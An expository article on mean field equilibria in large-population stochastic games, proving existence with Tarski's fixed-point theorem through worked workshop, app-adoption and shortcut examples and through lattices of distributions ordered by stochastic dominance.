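# Mean field equilibria in large-population stochastic games: proving existence with Tarski's fixed-point theorem

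## From a game with many players to a fixed point on distributions

In a stochastic game, players interact over time, and their choices and chance together determine how their circumstances change. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953 with a single state shared by all players. In the version that economists and engineers use for large populations, each player has her own state, such as a firm's capacity, a computer owner's level of security, or a trader's experience. A computer can often find an equilibrium for a handful of players but usually not for hundreds, so researchers commonly replace the large population with a continuum of players, each of whom reacts only to the distribution of everyone's states. A mean field equilibrium is a distribution that reproduces itself when all players respond optimally to it.

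To prove that such a distribution exists, we show that a map has a fixed point, which is a point the map sends to itself. Most existence proofs for games rely on continuity. Others rely on order. If higher distributions lead to higher responses, a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955 gives a fixed point, often with less continuity than the alternatives need. To apply the theorem, we first have to express the game as a map on distributions.

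### The game

Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, set up the game in discrete time. In each period, a player in state $x$, a number from a closed and bounded set $X$, picks an action $a$ from a feasible set $A(x)$. She receives a payoff $\pi$ and moves to a random new state, with probabilities given by the transition kernel $P$. A payoff received $t$ periods from now has weight $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so later payoffs count for less. Each player maximises her expected discounted sum of payoffs, and all players share the same $\pi$, $P$ and $\beta$.

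Both the payoff and the kernel may depend on the other players. In an *anonymous stochastic game*, they depend on the others only through the population distribution $f$, the share of other players in each state, so the payoff becomes $\pi(x,a,f)$ and the kernel $P(\cdot \mid x,a,f)$. For example, a firm in such a game cares how many rivals have large plants, but not which ones.

In a small example, each of many workshops has equipment that is either outdated ($x=0$) or current ($x=1$). Outdated equipment earns nothing. Current equipment earns $1+2f$ per period, where $f$ is the share of other workshops whose equipment is current. Earnings rise with $f$ because workshops with matching equipment can pass jobs to one another. Maintenance ($a=1$) costs 0.9 and gives a 0.7 chance of having current equipment next period; without maintenance ($a=0$), the chance is 0.2. The per-period payoff is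 therefore $\pi(x,a,f) = x(1+2f) - 0.9a$, and the discount factor is $\beta = 0.9$.

### What it costs to track everyone

The usual solution concept for stochastic games is Markov perfect equilibrium, a profile of Markov strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others after every possible history. A Markov strategy depends only on the parts of the past that still matter for payoffs. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define these parts precisely by grouping histories into the fewest classes such that, if everyone else conditions only on the class, a player faces the same decision problem after every history in a class. They recommend the concept partly because Markov strategies are "the simplest form of behavior that is consistent with rationality".

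In a large population the simplest form is not simple. What matters for a player in an anonymous game is her own state and the number of rivals in each state. There are $\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}$ ways to spread $n$ interchangeable rivals over $k$ states. For 50 rivals and 10 states that is

$$\binom{59}{9} = 12{,}565{,}671{,}261,$$

about 12.6 billion. Anonymity has already done a great deal here, since with named rivals there would be $10^{50}$ arrangements. But a strategy still has to specify an action for every arrangement combined with each of the player's own 10 states, some 126 billion entries in all. For an industry with 20 firms and 40 firm states, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, put the memory needed to store one strategy at more than 20 million gigabytes.

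The other objection is about plausibility, and faster computers would not remove it. Adlakha and Johari argue that when there are thousands of players, it is hard to believe that each one tracks the exact state of all the others, and even harder to believe that she plans for every configuration they might reach.

### What the continuum does

Suppose all $n$ workshops carry out maintenance. The share with current equipment next period has mean 0.7 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.21/n}$. The standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points with 50 workshops, enough to be worth watching, and 0.2 points with 50,000. A single workshop's influence shrinks faster. By changing its own state, it moves the share by 2 percentage points with 50 workshops and by 0.002 points with 50,000. Both effects vanish in the continuum limit, so the distribution evolves without randomness and no player can move it.

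The first of these requires the players' shocks to be independent. In *Mean Field Equilibrium*, Light and Weintraub (2020) therefore assume that the players' next states are independent of one another given the history of play. This excludes common noise, which is randomness that affects all players at once. For example, a jump in the price of spare parts affects every workshop, so it does not average out even when there are many workshops.

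There is a technical snag in the phrase "averages out" when the players really are a continuum. Give every number between 0 and 1 its own independent coin toss. The resulting pattern of heads and tails is in general so irregular that the share of heads is undefined: the set of numbers that came up heads has no length in the ordinary sense. One repair is to construct a richer space of players and events on which a law of large numbers does hold exactly. The other is to leave individual players out of the model and to treat the distribution itself as the basic object, which the kernel then carries from one period to the next. Mean field models take the second course, as Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, point out. The law of large numbers then enters as the reason for taking the model seriously, and no step of the existence proof uses it. (How closely the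 limit describes a finite population is a separate matter.)

With the distribution out of her hands, a player has a one-person problem. Suppose she conjectures that the population distribution is $f$ and will stay there. Then nothing she needs to react to changes except her own state, and she can restrict herself to an *oblivious strategy*, a rule $\mu$ that assigns an action $\mu(x)$ to each state $x$ of her own. In the game with 10 states, such a rule has 10 entries instead of 126 billion. She finds the best one by dynamic programming. Her highest attainable value from state $x$, written $V(x \mid f)$, satisfies the Bellman equation

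$$V(x \mid f) = \max_{a \in A(x)} \left\{ \pi(x,a,f) + \beta \int_X V(x' \mid f)\, P(dx' \mid x,a,f) \right\},$$

which balances today's payoff against the discounted average value of tomorrow's state. An action that attains the maximum is optimal in state $x$. "Oblivious" is a slightly unfair word for this, since the player does take the others into account through $f$. She ignores only their momentary fluctuations.

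A workshop's equipment today does not affect its chance of having current equipment next period, so the advantage of current over outdated equipment is only the extra it earns this period, $V(1 \mid f) - V(0 \mid f) = 1+2f$. Maintenance raises the chance of having current equipment next period by 0.5, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 \times (1+2f)$ after discounting. Since maintenance costs 0.9, it is worthwhile when $1+2f \geq 2$, that is, when at least half of the other workshops have current equipment.

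### The response map

So far $f$ has been a conjecture. The consistency requirement takes two steps.

Let $B(f)$ be the set of oblivious strategies that are optimal against $f$. This set may contain several strategies, and we have not yet ruled out that it is empty.

Then suppose that everyone uses some strategy $\mu$ from $B(f)$ while the kernel is evaluated at $f$. Each player's state now follows a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is. An *invariant distribution* of the chain is a distribution $g$ that one more period leaves unchanged:

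$$g(S) = \int_X P(S \mid x, \mu(x), f)\, g(dx) \quad \text{for every (measurable) set } S \text{ of states.}$$

Write $D(\mu,f)$ for the set of such $g$. There may be several, if for instance the chain can get stuck in different parts of the state space. The composition of the two steps is the *response map*

$$\Phi(f) = \{\, g : g \in D(\mu,f) \text{ for some } \mu \in B(f) \,\}.$$

The map $\Phi$ takes a conjectured distribution to the distributions that optimal play against it would sustain. A *mean field equilibrium* is a pair $(\mu,f)$ with $\mu \in B(f)$ and $f \in D(\mu,f)$, which means that the strategy $\mu$ is optimal against the distribution $f$, and $f$ results from everyone using $\mu$. Hence $f$ is an equilibrium distribution exactly when $f \in \Phi(f)$.

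In the workshop game, nobody maintains when $f < 0.5$, and the invariant share of current equipment is $\Phi(f) = 0.2$. When $f > 0.5$, everybody maintains and $\Phi(f) = 0.7$. There are therefore two equilibria, at 0.2 and at 0.7, because owners have a reason to maintain only if they expect enough others to do so. At $f = 0.5$ all strategies are equally good. Never maintaining leads to a share of 0.2, always maintaining to 0.7, maintaining only when the equipment is current to 0.4, and maintaining only when it is outdated to about 0.47. None of these shares equals 0.5, so there is no equilibrium at the threshold. If owners could randomise, there would be a third equilibrium at 0.5, with each owner maintaining with probability 0.6, but an oblivious strategy in Adlakha and Johari's sense specifies one action per state.

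The jump at 0.5 is typical of games with few actions. In *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, Neumann (2019) considers a class of continuous-time games with finitely many states and actions. She proves that either the game is trivial, with the same action optimal whatever the other players do, or there is some distribution at which two actions are both optimal. Much of the theory assumes a unique optimal response to every distribution, so it does not apply to the nontrivial games.

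When the kernel depends on $f$, the distribution $\Phi(f)$ is the one that would persist if transitions continued as though the population were still at $f$, even though it has moved. The assumed and resulting distributions agree only at a fixed point, so $\Phi$ should not be read as a forecast. Light and Weintraub use a different map, which applies one period of optimal play to the conjecture $f$ instead of following the chain to an invariant distribution. The two maps have the same fixed points, because a distribution is invariant under its own dynamics exactly when one period leaves it unchanged. They can differ away from the fixed points, so a property such as monotonicity has to be checked for whichever map a proof uses.

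The construction also covers games in which players respond to other players' actions as well as their states. In a model of advertising, for example, rivals' current spending matters. The population distribution is then over state-action pairs, and it must satisfy the consistency condition.

### When the unknown is a path

The equilibrium just defined is stationary: the distribution is the same in every period, and where the population began plays no part. Many problems have a starting point and an end. Given an initial distribution $m_0$ and a last date $T$, the conjecture becomes a whole path $m = (m_0, m_1, \dots, m_T)$. The player's problem now changes with the calendar, so her strategy depends on the date as well as on her state, and she solves it backwards from $T$. With the optimal strategies $\mu_t$ in hand, one pushes the population forwards from $m_0$:

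$$m_{t+1}(S) = \int_X P(S \mid x, \mu_t(x), m_t)\, m_t(dx).$$

In equilibrium, the path of distributions that players assume is the same as the path their best responses produce. This condition doesn't involve an invariant distribution, which removes one of the two steps that could fail, but it makes the unknown larger. Neumann gives this as a reason for studying stationary equilibria. With finitely many states, the unknown in the stationary problem is one list of shares, whereas in the continuous-time path problem it is a function of time. In continuous time with smoothly moving states, the backward and forward calculations become a pair of coupled differential equations, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the player's value and the Fokker–Planck equation for the distribution.

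Suppose the workshops operate at dates 0, 1 and 2 and then close, and 20 per cent of them start with current equipment. Maintenance at date 2 is pointless. By the same calculation as before, maintenance at dates 0 and 1 pays if at least half the workshops will have current equipment at the following date. The share of workshops with current equipment can therefore be either 0.2 or 0.7 at each of dates 1 and 2, which gives four equilibrium paths: (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.7), (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.7). Compared date by date, the first path is the lowest and the last is the highest, but the middle two cannot be ranked against each other.

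### Where the idea came from

Economists studied games with a continuum of players long before the term "mean field games" existed. David Schmeidler modelled one-shot versions in 1973, and Andreu Mas-Colell reformulated them in terms of distributions alone in 1984. Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986), in *Anonymous Sequential Games*, which appeared as a journal article in 1988, extended the idea to games played over time. Their existence theorem covers populations whose distribution evolves without randomness, and Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended it to aggregate uncertainty. In 1992 Hugo Hopenhayn used a continuum of firms to study an industry whose overall state stays constant, implicitly assuming, as Weintraub and colleagues remark, that a law of large numbers holds. Two groups developed the continuous-time theory independently. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic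 dynamic games*, looked for control rules that are optimal against a "mass effect" and together produce it. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions published a 2007 paper that helped to establish the name "mean field games", which comes from models in physics of very many interacting particles. In 2008 Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy introduced oblivious strategies for industries with finitely many firms, where each firm responds to the long-run average state of its industry. Adlakha and Johari gave the order-based existence proof for stationary equilibria in this framework; the journal version is Adlakha and Johari (2013), *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Strategic Complementarities*.

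### Higher distributions and payoffs that reinforce each other

To say that $\Phi$ sends higher distributions to higher distributions, one needs a meaning for "higher". The standard choice is first-order stochastic dominance. A distribution $f'$ dominates $f$ if it gives at least as much probability to exceeding every level. Equivalently, the average of every bounded nondecreasing function is at least as large under $f'$ as under $f$. In terms of the cumulative distribution functions $F'$ and $F$, which give the probability of being at or below each level, the condition is

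$$F'(y) \leq F(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The higher distribution has the lower cumulative function, since less of its mass lies at the bottom. (Adlakha and Johari print this inequality reversed in 2010. It is a slip: when they construct the lowest distribution that dominates two given ones, they correctly take the smaller of the two cumulative functions at each point.)

With three states, 0, 1 and 2, the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has cumulative values 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) dominates it because its cumulative values, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, are never higher. Not every pair is comparable. If half the population is in state 0 and half in state 2, the cumulative values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If everyone is in state 1, they are 0, 1 and 1. The first list is higher at state 0 and lower at state 1, so neither distribution dominates. With only two states, as in the workshop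 game, every pair is comparable, and the higher distribution is the one with the larger share in state 1.

A payoff function has *increasing differences* in two variables if raising one never reduces the gain from raising the other. The workshop payoff has increasing differences in a workshop's own state and the population share $f$. Moving from outdated to current equipment adds 1.4 to the period's earnings when $f = 0.2$ and 2.4 when $f = 0.7$. This is called strategic complementarity, which means that a player gains more from raising her own state or action when others' states or actions are higher.

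*Supermodularity* is the corresponding property among a single player's own variables, here $x$ and $a$. A payoff is supermodular in $(x,a)$ if, for any two pairs, the payoff at their coordinatewise maximum plus the payoff at their coordinatewise minimum is at least the sum of the payoffs at the two pairs. In the workshop game, the two sums are equal because state and maintenance enter the payoff separately. If maintenance instead cost only 0.7 when the equipment is already current, the payoffs at $f = 0.2$ would be 0.7 for maintaining current equipment, 1.4 for not maintaining it, −0.9 for maintaining outdated equipment and 0 for not maintaining it. The pairs (1,0) and (0,1) have maximum (1,1) and minimum (0,0), and $0.7 + 0 = 0.7$ exceeds $1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$. For smooth functions of real variables, Vives and Vravosinos express both properties as nonnegative cross-derivatives. When a model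 minimises costs instead of maximising payoffs, the inequality is reversed and the corresponding property is submodularity.

For a transition kernel, the tests apply to expected values. The kernel has stochastically increasing differences in $(x,a)$ and $f$ if the expected value of every bounded nondecreasing function of the next state has increasing differences in $(x,a)$ and $f$. If maintenance raised the chance of having current equipment by $0.3 + 0.3f$ instead of a constant 0.5, perhaps because owners learn from one another, the increase would be 0.36 at $f = 0.2$ and 0.51 at $f = 0.7$, and the kernel would satisfy this condition.

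Weaker conditions are enough to make a single static choice increase with a parameter. In 1994, Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon gave such conditions, which depend on the sign of a gain rather than its size. But Vives and Vravosinos note that these weaker properties may be lost when functions are added together or maximised over some of their variables. In every period, the Bellman equation adds a continuation value to the current payoff and then maximises over the action, so dynamic models usually assume the stronger versions.

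An equilibrium can fail to exist when the differences run in the other direction, as they do if the workshops compete. Let current equipment earn $3-2f$ instead of $1+2f$, so that each workshop loses business when others are up to date. The gain from current equipment now falls from 2.6 to 1.6 as $f$ rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Maintenance pays when $f$ is at most one half, so $\Phi(f)$ is 0.7 below the threshold and 0.2 above it. At the threshold the candidates are again 0.2, 0.4, about 0.47 and 0.7, and none of them is 0.5. Without randomisation, the game therefore has no mean field equilibrium. Here $\Phi$ jumps downward at the threshold, whereas in the original game it jumped upward and there was an equilibrium on each side of the jump.

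## Tarski's theorem and the ordering of distributions, in a one-period adoption game

Whether the workshop game has an equilibrium depends on which way its response map jumps. The reason does not involve dynamics and is easier to see in a one-period game.

### Three groups of players

Each member of a large population decides whether to adopt a new messaging app. If a share $s$ of the population adopts, an adopter with private cost $c$ gets $s - c$, and a player who stays out gets 0. A player adopts if $s \geq c$. The cost is 0 for 20 per cent of the players, 0.5 for 50 per cent and 0.9 for 30 per cent.

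If everyone conjectures the share $s$, the players with costs up to $s$ adopt. The response map is therefore

$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if } 0 \leq s < 0.5,\\ 0.7 & \text{if } 0.5 \leq s < 0.9,\\ 1 & \text{if } 0.9 \leq s \leq 1. \end{cases}$$

It has three fixed points, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, which are the equilibria. At 0.2, only the players without costs adopt. The middle group does not, because it would need a share of 0.5. At 0.7, the middle group also adopts but the high-cost group does not. At 1, everyone adopts.

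Now suppose the incentive is reversed. Each driver decides whether to take a shortcut, which is worth $1-s$ to her because other drivers slow her down. She takes it if $1-s \geq c$. With the same costs as before, the response is 1 when $s$ is at most 0.1, 0.7 when $s$ is above 0.1 but at most 0.5, and 0.2 when $s$ is above 0.5. No share equals the response to it, so there is no equilibrium in which all drivers with the same cost do the same thing. At $s = 0.5$, however, the middle group is indifferent. If 60 per cent of that group take the shortcut, the total share is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, as conjectured. The share is the same whether each driver in the group tosses a biased coin or the group splits.

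### The theorem and its proof

An ordered set is a *complete lattice* if every subset has a least upper bound (supremum) and a greatest lower bound (infimum). The interval $[0,1]$ is a complete lattice, but the set of rational numbers between 0 and 1 is not, because those whose square is below one half have no least rational upper bound. Since "every subset" includes the whole set, a complete lattice has a greatest and a least element. A map $\Phi$ is *monotone* if $x \leq y$ implies $\Phi(x) \leq \Phi(y)$.

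Tarski's theorem of 1955 is as follows.

> If $L$ is a complete lattice and $\Phi: L \to L$ is monotone, then $\Phi$ has a fixed point, and its fixed points form a complete lattice.

For existence, let $D$ be the set of points that the map does not lower,

$$D = \{x \in L : x \leq \Phi(x)\}.$$

It contains the least element of $L$, which no map can lower. Let $u$ be the supremum of $D$. Any $x$ in $D$ satisfies $x \leq u$, so $\Phi(x) \leq \Phi(u)$ by monotonicity, and hence

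$$x \leq \Phi(x) \leq \Phi(u).$$

Thus $\Phi(u)$ is an upper bound of $D$. Since $u$ is the least upper bound, $u \leq \Phi(u)$. Applying $\Phi$ to both sides gives $\Phi(u) \leq \Phi(\Phi(u))$, so $\Phi(u)$ belongs to $D$, and therefore $\Phi(u) \leq u$. The two inequalities give $\Phi(u) = u$.

Every fixed point belongs to $D$, so $u$ is the greatest fixed point. The same argument with the order reversed shows that the infimum of the points $x$ with $\Phi(x) \le x$ is the least fixed point.

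In the messaging game, $D$ consists of the intervals $[0, 0.2]$, $[0.5, 0.7]$ and $[0.9, 1]$, and its supremum is 1. The map does not raise the shares in $[0.2, 0.5)$ and $[0.7, 0.9)$ or the share 1, and the infimum of these shares is 0.2. The gaps in $D$ do not affect the proof, because it takes the supremum of the whole set directly.

In the shortcut game, $D$ is the interval $[0, 0.5]$, so $u = 0.5$, and $u \leq \Phi(u) = 0.7$ still holds. But the next step fails because the map sends 0.7 to 0.2. This means 0.7 is not in $D$, so we cannot conclude that $\Phi(u) \leq u$.

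To show that the fixed points form a complete lattice, let $W$ be any set of fixed points and let $w$ be its supremum in $L$, which need not be a fixed point. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, each $x$ in $W$ satisfies $x = \Phi(x) \leq \Phi(w)$, so $w \leq \Phi(w)$. Therefore $\Phi$ maps every point above $w$ to a point above $w$. The points from $w$ to the top of $L$ form a complete lattice, so the first part of the theorem gives a least fixed point among them. This is the least fixed point above all of $W$.

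The least equilibrium above a set of equilibria can be well above $w$, the set's supremum in the interval. Suppose that half of the players have costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the other half all have cost 0.5. Then $\Phi(s) = s$ for every $s$ below 0.5, and $\Phi(s) = 1$ from 0.5 upwards, so the equilibria are 1 and all shares below 0.5. The equilibria below 0.5 have supremum 0.5, which is not an equilibrium, and the least equilibrium above them all is 1.

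Also in 1955, Anne Davis proved a converse, that a lattice is complete if every monotone map from the lattice to itself has a fixed point. Tarski's theorem therefore needs the completeness assumption, at least when the ordered set is a lattice.

The tie rule made $\Phi$ single-valued, but it also hid three more equilibria that the messaging game has if indifferent players may choose as they like. At 0, nobody adopts, and even the players without costs are indifferent. At 0.5, 60 per cent of the middle group adopt, and at 0.9, two thirds of the high-cost group do. In games with complementarities, as Vives and Vravosinos describe, one applies Tarski's theorem separately to the largest and the smallest best responses. Here, resolving all ties upwards gives the greatest equilibrium, 1, and resolving them downwards gives the least, 0. Neither map has 0.5 or 0.9 as a fixed point, so the method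 finds the greatest and least equilibria but may miss some of those between them.

### What other fixed-point theorems assume

The usual alternatives to Tarski's theorem put their conditions on distances, continuity and convexity.

| Theorem | Space | Map | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banach | Complete metric space | Shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor below 1 | Exactly one fixed point, and iteration from any start converges to it |
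| Brouwer | Nonempty, compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions | Continuous | At least one fixed point |
| Kakutani | Same as for Brouwer | Set-valued, with nonempty convex values and a closed graph | At least one fixed point |
| Tarski | Complete lattice | Monotone | A greatest and a least fixed point, and a complete lattice of fixed points |

Banach's theorem does not apply to the messaging game because the map from conjectures to responses is not a contraction. The conjectures 0.49 and 0.5 are 0.01 apart, but their responses are 0.5 apart. The map also has three fixed points, and a contraction can have only one. Brouwer's theorem does not apply either, because it requires a continuous map and this one has jumps.

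Kakutani's theorem does apply once indifferent players may choose either action. The response at $s = 0.5$ is then the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.7, with one value for each fraction of the middle group that adopts. With this interval included, the graph is closed (limits of responses are responses to the limiting conjecture) and has no gap, so it must cross the diagonal whichever way it jumped. This restores the equilibrium at 0.5 in the shortcut game. Kakutani's theorem covers both directions of the incentive, but it relies on mixing or splitting to make the set of responses convex. Tarski's theorem covers only one direction but requires neither convexity nor continuity, so actions can be indivisible and payoffs need not be concave.

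In two-player games, reversing the order on one player's actions can turn a decreasing response into an increasing one. Vives and Vravosinos mention the Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose quantities, as the typical case. This doesn't work for the shortcut, because the conjecture and the response are both shares of the same population. Reversing the order on one also reverses it on the other, so a decreasing map remains decreasing.

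When only one number has to be determined, existence does not require monotonicity. A map from $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point if it has no downward jumps, so it may decrease as long as it does so continuously. Vives and Vravosinos trace this result to Tarski's 1955 paper as well. The proof relies on the graph of the map meeting the diagonal, so it does not apply to a distribution over many states, which cannot be described by a single number.

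Tarski's theorem does not require the map to be continuous, but it still requires a form of compactness. It applies to complete lattices, in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Nendel (2019), in *A note on stochastic dominance and compactness*, recalls a result of Garrett Birkhoff and Orrin Frink that a lattice is complete exactly when it is compact in the topology generated by its closed intervals.

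### Distributions on an interval

The share $s$ is a distribution over two actions. With a continuum of states, the unknown is a distribution on an interval, say $[0,1]$, ordered by first-order stochastic dominance. Tarski's theorem requires every set of such distributions to have a supremum and an infimum.

The supremum of two distributions has the smaller of their cumulative values at each state, and the infimum has the larger. In the earlier incomparable pair on the states 0, 1 and 2, one distribution has cumulative values 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the other has 0, 1 and 1. The smaller values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the supremum puts half its mass on state 1 and half on state 2. The larger values are 0.5, 1 and 1, so the infimum puts half on state 0 and half on state 1.

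For an arbitrary nonempty family of distributions on $[0,1]$ with cumulative functions $F_i$, define

$$\overline{F}(y) = \inf_i F_i(y).$$

The function $\overline{F}$ is nondecreasing and equals 1 at $y = 1$. It is also continuous from the right, as a cumulative function must be. If $\overline{F}(y) < k$, then some $F_i(y) < k$, and this $F_i$ stays below $k$ slightly to the right of $y$, which keeps $\overline{F}$ below $k$ there too. So $\overline{F}$ is the cumulative function of a distribution, and this distribution dominates every member of the family. Any other upper bound has a cumulative function that is at most every $F_i$, and hence at most $\overline{F}$, so the distribution is the supremum.

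The infimum can need a correction when there are infinitely many distributions. Let $F_n$ be the cumulative function of a point mass at $1/n$, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $1/n$. The largest value at each level is 0 at $y = 0$ and 1 at every $y > 0$. This function isn't continuous from the right at 0, so it isn't the cumulative function of any distribution. Replacing the value at each jump by the limit from the right gives the cumulative function of a point mass at 0, which is the correct infimum. Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Mean Field Games*, make this correction for cumulative functions. Nendel works with the probabilities of exceeding each level, where the infimum likewise needs the correction and the supremum doesn't.

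On the whole real line the lattice is no longer complete. For example, the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on have no upper bound, because the mass moves off to infinity. Kertz and Rösler, in *Complete Lattices of Probability Measures with Applications to Martingale Theory*, proved that every nonempty set of distributions with an upper and a lower bound still has a supremum and an infimum. Nendel adds that an increasing or decreasing bounded sequence of distributions converges weakly to its supremum or infimum. (Weak convergence means that the averages of every bounded continuous function converge.) On a closed interval the point masses at the two ends are always such bounds, so both results apply to every nonempty set and every increasing or decreasing sequence of distributions there.

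Paths of distributions add no difficulty when there are finitely many dates, because one can take the bounds date by date. In continuous time, the supremum of uncountably many paths might not be measurable in time. Nendel shows that some countable subset of the paths always has the same supremum, so the supremum is measurable.

### Two state variables

Suppose that each workshop's state describes both its equipment and whether its staff are untrained (0) or trained (1). One state is at least as high as another if it is at least as high in both respects, so $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are not comparable. One distribution dominates another if it gives at least as much probability to every *upper set*, a set that contains every state above any of its members. Apart from the empty set and the set of all states, there are four upper sets: the state with both advantages, the states with current equipment,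 the states with trained staff, and the states with at least one of the two advantages.

| Distribution | Both | Current equipment | Trained staff | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: half $(0,0)$, half $(1,1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_2$: half $(1,0)$, half $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $u_1$: half $(1,1)$, half $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $u_2$: half $(1,1)$, half $(0,1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

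Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ dominate $f_1$ and $f_2$. A least upper bound of $f_1$ and $f_2$ would have to lie above both of them and below $u_1$ and $u_2$, so its row would have to be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. No distribution has this row. If half of the workshops have both advantages, and only half have current equipment and only half have trained staff, then no workshop has exactly one advantage, so the last entry would have to be 0.5, not 1.

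So $f_1$ and $f_2$ have no supremum. They do have minimal upper bounds (upper bounds with no other upper bound below them), including $u_1$ and $u_2$. There are infinitely many, because any distribution that puts half its mass on $(1,1)$ and divides the other half between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is a minimal upper bound. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) gives the mirror image of this example, with two maximal lower bounds, and credits it to a 1977 paper by Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien.

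With one state variable, the upper sets are nested, so any list of probabilities that falls as the level rises describes a distribution. Taking the larger probability at each level from two such lists gives another distribution. With two state variables, upper sets can overlap without one containing the other. Their probabilities must then satisfy addition rules, and taking the larger probability for each set can break those rules.

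The failure is typical of distributions over several variables, according to Scarsini and Muller (2006), although some families with strong restrictions on dependence are still lattices. For example, if equipment and training are independent in every distribution, one distribution dominates another exactly when it does so in each variable separately, and one can build the bounds variable by variable. But the response map would then have to preserve independence, and it rarely will when owners with better equipment have more reason to train their staff.

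### Chains are enough

Tarski's proof takes the supremum of $D$, a set we know little about beforehand. A proof that starts at the least element and works upward needs far fewer suprema.

A *chain* is a set in which any two elements are comparable. Call an ordered set *chain-complete* if every nonempty chain has a supremum and an infimum, and suppose that it also has a least element $x_0$ and a greatest element. Since $x_0$ is the least element, $x_0 \leq \Phi(x_0)$. Applying a monotone $\Phi$ again and again gives

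$$x_0 \leq \Phi(x_0) \leq \Phi(\Phi(x_0)) \leq \dots$$

This is a chain, so it has a supremum, and $\Phi$ does not lower that supremum. The iteration stops if the supremum is a fixed point and otherwise continues from there, through further infinite stages if necessary. It has to end, because each step reaches a new element and there can't be more steps than elements in the set. No stage rises above any fixed point, so the iteration ends at the least one. Descending from the greatest element leads to the greatest fixed point in the same way. George Markowsky proved in 1976 that a monotone map on such a set has a least and a greatest fixed point, and that its fixed points again form a chain-complete set.

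The climb is short if $\Phi$ is continuous in the sense that it preserves suprema of increasing sequences. Write $x_n$ for the result of applying $\Phi$ to $x_0$ $n$ times, and $u$ for the supremum of the $x_n$. Then

$$\Phi(u) = \sup_n \Phi(x_n) = \sup_n x_{n+1} = u.$$

This is Kleene's theorem. It gives the least fixed point as the limit of an ordinary sequence, and it requires suprema only for increasing sequences. Economists often use a version called the Tarski–Kantorovich theorem, which also covers decreasing sequences that start at the top. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, notes that without continuity the sequences in general have to be transfinite, even on a complete lattice. The starting point also matters. In one of Olszewski's examples, two team members each match the other's last effort, so if they start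 with unequal efforts, they swap them forever. The response is monotone and continuous, but only starting at the bottom or the top guarantees an increasing or decreasing sequence.

Distributions on a compact ordered space are chain-complete, whatever the number of state variables, as long as the order survives limits (if $x_n \leq y_n$ for all $n$, the limits have the same order). Along an increasing chain of distributions, the average of a continuous nondecreasing function $h$ never decreases and cannot exceed the maximum of $h$, so it converges. The limit for the sum of two such functions is the sum of their limits, as it would be for averages. By a standard representation theorem, the limits are in fact averages under some distribution, which is the supremum of the chain. This argument fails for $f_1$ and $f_2$ because the larger average may come from $f_1$ for one function and from $f_2$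 for another, so the larger average for the sum of the functions need not equal the sum of the larger averages.

Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues (2017) prove chain-completeness along these lines in *A qualitative theory of large games with strategic complementarities*. They write the step for all bounded measurable nondecreasing functions, but it fails for some discontinuous ones. For example, the point masses at $1 - 1/n$ rise to the point mass at 1, but each gives the state 1 probability 0, while the limit gives it probability 1. The argument works with continuous functions when the order is preserved under limits.

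### Large games without a lattice

In the one-period games of Balbus and co-authors, players differ in characteristics such as wealth or location, and payoffs may depend on who takes which action. The unknown is then a joint distribution $\tau$ of characteristics and actions, so more than one dimension is hard to avoid. Such distributions do not in general form a lattice.

The components of each player's action must reinforce one another, and a higher $\tau$ must not make a higher action less attractive to her. Because the game has only one period, there is no continuation value to add to the payoff, so the weaker conditions of Milgrom and Shannon are enough. The payoff must be continuous in her own action, so that a best response exists, but it may jump as $\tau$ changes.

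Let each player choose her greatest best response to $\tau$, and write $\overline{T}(\tau)$ for the resulting joint distribution. The map $\overline{T}$ is monotone, so by Markowsky's theorem it has a greatest fixed point, which is an equilibrium. It is also the greatest equilibrium. In any equilibrium $\tau$, almost everyone plays a best response no higher than the greatest one, so $\overline{T}(\tau)$ dominates $\tau$, and every distribution with this property lies at or below the greatest fixed point. The same reasoning with least best responses gives a least equilibrium.

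In one application in Balbus and colleagues' paper, consumers compare themselves with a particular rank in the distribution of consumption, such as the median. The median here is the lowest level that at least half of the population does not exceed. If exactly half of the population consumes 1 unit and half consumes 2, the median is 1, but if a tiny fraction of people move from 1 to 2, it becomes 2. The median therefore lacks the continuity under weak convergence that the standard existence proofs require. But it never falls when the distribution rises, and if utility is concave in the gap between one's own consumption and the median, this monotonicity is enough to prove that a greatest and a least equilibrium exist. Balbus and colleagues use continuity along monotone sequences only to compute these equilibria by iteration.

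Sometimes one can recover the lattice by changing the unknown. If players care only about an aggregate of the others' behavior, such as average consumption, one can apply Tarski's theorem to the aggregate instead of the joint distribution. This works in the messaging game because a player needs to know only the share $s$, not who adopts at each cost.

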